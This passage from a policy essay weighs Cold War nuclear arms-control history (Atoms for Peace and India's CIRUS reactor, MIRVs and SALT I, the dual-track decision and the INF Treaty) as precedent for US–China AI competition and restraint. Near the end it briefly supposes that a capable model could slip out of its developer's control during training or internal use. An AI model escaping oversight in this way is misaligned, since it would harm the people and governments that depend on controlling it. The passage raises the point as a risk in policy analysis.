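In December 1953, President Eisenhower made a different offer, promising help with reactors, materials and training to countries that used nuclear technology peacefully. The Soviet Union eventually joined the International Atomic Energy Agency, which grew out of the proposal in 1957, but neither superpower slowed its weapons programme in return. The American stockpile grew more than tenfold by 1960.

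The offer had more effect on countries without nuclear weapons, and India illustrates both its benefits and its drawbacks. Canada agreed in 1955 to supply a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States agreed to supply the reactor's heavy water. CIRUS started up in July 1960 and, according to the Nuclear Museum, produced most of the plutonium for India's first nuclear test, in May 1974.

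India had promised to use both the reactor and the heavy water peacefully. Abraham and Ramana say this promise is one reason India described its test as a "peaceful" nuclear explosion, although such an explosion is technically no different from a bomb's. In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a State Department cable sent on the day of the test, Schneider (1974) recalls that the United States had told India in writing in 1970 that it would not count nuclear explosives as a peaceful use. Schneider also cites a 1972 Canadian assessment that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses.

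By then the reactor had been running for a decade, and a written warning could not undo the plutonium production. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a collection of declassified documents, describes the safeguards on CIRUS as lax. India had capable scientists and a growing programme of its own, so it might have built a bomb without this help, though probably later.

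Atoms for Peace did help to establish a system of inspections. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also held the number down. The result is mixed for the entente strategy. Many countries accepted conditions in exchange for benefits, as Amodei hopes they would with AI, but the main rival took part without limiting its weapons, and one recipient used the benefits to become a nuclear power.

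### Multiple warheads and SALT I

In August 1968 the United States began testing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads to different targets. The Soviet Union did not test its own until 1973. MIRVs made a crisis more dangerous because a country that fired first could destroy several enemy missiles with each one it launched. Both sides therefore had a reason to fire before they lost their missiles.

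Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, reconstructs from American records how the United States passed up an early ban. Gerard Smith, the chief American arms control official, proposed in 1969 that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of missile launchers and ban MIRVs and missile defences. He warned President Nixon and his advisers that if an agreement left out a kind of weapon, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

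An early ban would have been easier to check. Satellites and radar could detect test flights, but only inspectors on the ground could count the warheads inside a deployed missile, and the Soviet Union refused such inspections. The two sides therefore had to agree before either finished testing. By June 1969 the United States had carried out seven tests and scheduled 21 more for the next 12 months.

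Nixon wanted to preserve the American technological advantage and forbade Smith to submit his plan. Congress was pressing for a ban, so in April 1970 the White House offered one that it expected Moscow to reject. The proposal required on-site inspections and would have banned further testing, which the United States had nearly finished, but allowed production. In reply, Moscow proposed a ban on production and deployment that would have left it free to test.

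The United States finished testing that summer. Raymond Garthoff, who served on the American delegation, explained in an interview published by the National Security Archive that a test ban then became unacceptable to Moscow because, if the agreement later broke down, the United States would have MIRVs ready to deploy and the Soviet Union would have none.

SALT I, which Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972, limited launchers but not MIRVs. The Soviet Union could have 1,607 land-based long-range missiles and 740 submarine-launched missiles, while the United States could have 1,054 and 656. The United States was still ahead in warheads, by about 5,900 to 3,700. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told senators that this lead would last through the five-year agreement even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. In Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, he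 later defended the American totals as exactly the forces the Pentagon had chosen long before the talks. That answers the charge that he gave anything away, but it also means the limits did not block anything the United States had planned.

The Soviet Union began to deploy MIRVs in 1974 and then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. At that rate, a lead of 2,200 warheads would last 4.4 years if the leader added none. In 1969, Smith's agency had already expected that by 1978 the Soviets could fit eight warheads on each of their largest missiles, so 400 such missiles could carry 3,200 warheads.

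In May 1973 Kissinger asked Brezhnev to accept a freeze under which the United States would keep MIRVs on its land-based missiles and the Soviet Union would stop testing them. Kissinger privately told a colleague that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". Brezhnev flatly rejected it. The next year Kissinger offered to let the Soviets have more missiles in total if they accepted fewer with MIRVs, but Brezhnev insisted on equal numbers.

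In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully", according to Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009). In Time's *The Detente Dilemma* he put more of the blame on the failure to reach a second agreement, at a time when the United States lacked "a functioning President and a united American Government". Both explanations may be partly right. American military leaders argued in 1969 that a testing moratorium meant trusting an unpredictable adversary, and Kieninger grants that nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's freeze that year. But the United States never found out, because it did not offer the freeze while one could still have been fair to both sides.

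### The dual-track decision

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was replacing its older medium-range missiles with the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO had no comparable missiles on land. On 12 December 1979 its ministers decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe and, at the same time, to propose talks on limiting both sides' missiles.

Declassified records in *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (Burr, 2009) show that allies disagreed about how to combine the two tracks, deployment and negotiation. British diplomats thought NATO would bargain from weakness until it had missiles of its own, and they feared that talks would become an excuse not to deploy any. West Germany wanted the two tracks "meshed" and refused to be the only country to host the missiles. Norway's ambassador cautioned that the new weapons should not become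 an obstacle to negotiations.

The immediate results were bad. The Soviet leadership saw the plan as a threatening escalation. Burr reports that some in Moscow felt they now had nothing to lose by invading Afghanistan, and Soviet troops invaded later that month. When the first American missiles arrived in late 1983, the Soviet Union walked out of the talks.

Four years later, on 8 December 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty also allowed far more intrusive inspections than earlier agreements had.

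Gassert, Geiger and Wentker point out in *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It* that these missiles made up only 3 to 4% of existing nuclear arsenals, and that both sides could remove the warheads before destroying the missiles. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. By then both countries also felt that the treaty constrained their response to China, which it didn't cover.

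### Did the missiles or Gorbachev produce the treaty?

The INF Treaty is the best precedent for arming first and limiting later, so it matters why the Soviet Union agreed to it. CSIS's *A New Euromissile Crisis* summarises the often-repeated account in which Soviet missiles upset the balance, NATO threatened to match them and the treaty proved NATO right. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Kieninger reports that Secretary of State George Shultz similarly believed a build-up had to come before a treaty, because Moscow wasn't prepared to reduce its SS-20s.

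A private remark by Gorbachev supports this account. NATO's new missiles included the Pershing II, which could reach Soviet targets in less than 15 minutes and which the Soviet Union could not defend against. At a planning session in October 1986, he called these missiles "a gun pressed to our temple". He was speaking to his own officials and had no reason to flatter NATO, so the remark is good evidence that the deployment worried him.

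Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, put more weight on changes inside the Soviet Union. Soviet war plans required troops to advance 150 kilometres a day. General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 found that troops could not advance even 50 on a nuclear battlefield, and that most would die of radiation poisoning. Military planners had therefore begun to doubt that they could win a nuclear war in Europe years before NATO's decision. The ageing leaders who preceded Gorbachev did little about these doubts. He took over in March 1985 and wanted to end an arms race that he considered dangerous to humanity and ruinous to the Soviet economy.

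How Gorbachev made his concessions also fits this explanation. He had insisted on linking medium-range missiles to limits on long-range weapons and on Reagan's planned missile defence. In February 1987 he dropped the link after his adviser Alexander Yakovlev wrote him a memorandum. The National Security Archive (2019) notes that Yakovlev argued mainly from American politics. He reasoned that Reagan was weakened by scandal and had two years left, so Moscow had to show it was serious if it wanted any agreement with him. In a meeting with Shultz that April, Gorbachev also agreed to give up the new Oka missile, although the Soviets had tested it only to 400 kilometres, below the treaty's range. He kept his chief military adviser out of that part of the meeting. The Soviet Union had to destroy 239 Oka missiles.

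Savranskaya and Blanton acknowledge that historians still can't see the Soviet General Staff's archives, so the debate isn't over. The timing suggests that the missiles and Gorbachev both mattered. The American missiles were in place for more than a year before he came to power, and Moscow offered nothing new in that time. If the pressure had been enough by itself, his predecessors should have given way. But without the missiles, NATO would have had much less to trade, and Gorbachev would have found it harder to present the treaty to his generals as a gain in security. NATO could not have planned for a Soviet leader who wanted to end the arms race, and Granieri, in *It's Only Easy in Retrospect*, warns against treating the outcome as inevitable.

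### What the successful limits had in common

No follower in these cases accepted a limit that would have kept it behind. Stalin refused such an arrangement in 1946, and Brezhnev refused one in 1973. SALT I came after a Soviet build-up had turned American superiority into what a Department of Defense history calls strategic parity. The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but it left both countries with none of the missiles it covered. China may well accept unequal sacrifices in AI if both sides end up equal. But these cases give little reason to expect it to accept a permanent American lead, which the decisive-lead version of race-then-restrain requires.

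The timing of the offer also mattered. NATO announced its deployment and its willingness to negotiate on the same day, four years before the first missiles arrived. From 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviets scrapped their own missiles, so Moscow could see what it would gain by agreeing. The United States kept MIRVs out of the bargain until it had finished testing them, and by then it had much less reason to give them up.

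A dual-track policy for AI would therefore tell Beijing now which American measures it could avoid or reverse, and what it would have to do in return. Export controls are the obvious measure to trade. Amodei's plan to keep them during negotiations resembles NATO continuing to deploy missiles while it talked, but NATO was prepared to scrap all of them for the right agreement. Amodei has not said what agreement would persuade him to give up the controls.

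Governments also preferred limits they could check from outside. The New Indian Express gives the example of the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. SALT I likewise limited launchers, which satellites could count. The INF Treaty went further because Gorbachev, to the Americans' surprise, accepted inspectors on Soviet soil. Political change can therefore make up for what satellites miss, but governments usually got limits by choosing something visible and agreeing before it became hidden, as MIRVs did once flight testing ended.

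### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Once each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked, extra weapons added little. Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that more power no longer necessarily meant more "usable political strength". Both countries could stop at a level each considered enough. Unlike warheads, AI systems could help to design their successors. Under such recursive self-improvement, a lead could help to produce a larger one, so neither government would know what level was enough.

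Nuclear weapons also don't pursue goals of their own. Accidents aside, a missile does no damage until someone launches it, so NATO could deploy missiles as bargaining chips, keep them for several years and then destroy them. A company that trains a dangerously capable model may lose control of it during training or internal use, before anyone can offer to give it up in negotiations. Arming first was risky in the Cold War mainly because of what the enemy might do, while in AI the leader's own systems are a danger to it. This difference weakens the precedent for racing, and it could also make restraint easier than it was with missiles if Tegmark is right that each country would limit AI out of self-interest.

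Destroying a weapon is also easier to confirm than deleting an AI model. Inspectors could watch a missile being cut up and know it would never fly again, but a company could delete a model in front of them and keep a copy elsewhere.

The cost of their militaries pushed the superpowers towards agreement. Nixon could not afford to escalate the nuclear arms race while paying for the war in Vietnam, and Gorbachev wanted to free the Soviet economy from its military burden. Frontier AI, by contrast, attracts investment and earns revenue. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at an expected value of more than $2 trillion, according to The New Indian Express. Industry also lobbied for weapons during the Cold War. A former Soviet official told American interviewers that missile designers and factories had pushed hard for the SS-20, and that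 only a handful of officials made the decision. But those factories depended on the state for orders, whereas AI companies have paying customers who would miss the product. Of the four cases, only Atoms for Peace involved a technology with a large civilian market, and its peaceful uses helped India get its plutonium.

The nuclear powers also had more time than the United States has in AI, where its lead is a matter of months. The United States began testing MIRVs five years before the Soviet Union and still failed to use that lead to get a ban. The INF Treaty came eight years after NATO's dual-track decision.
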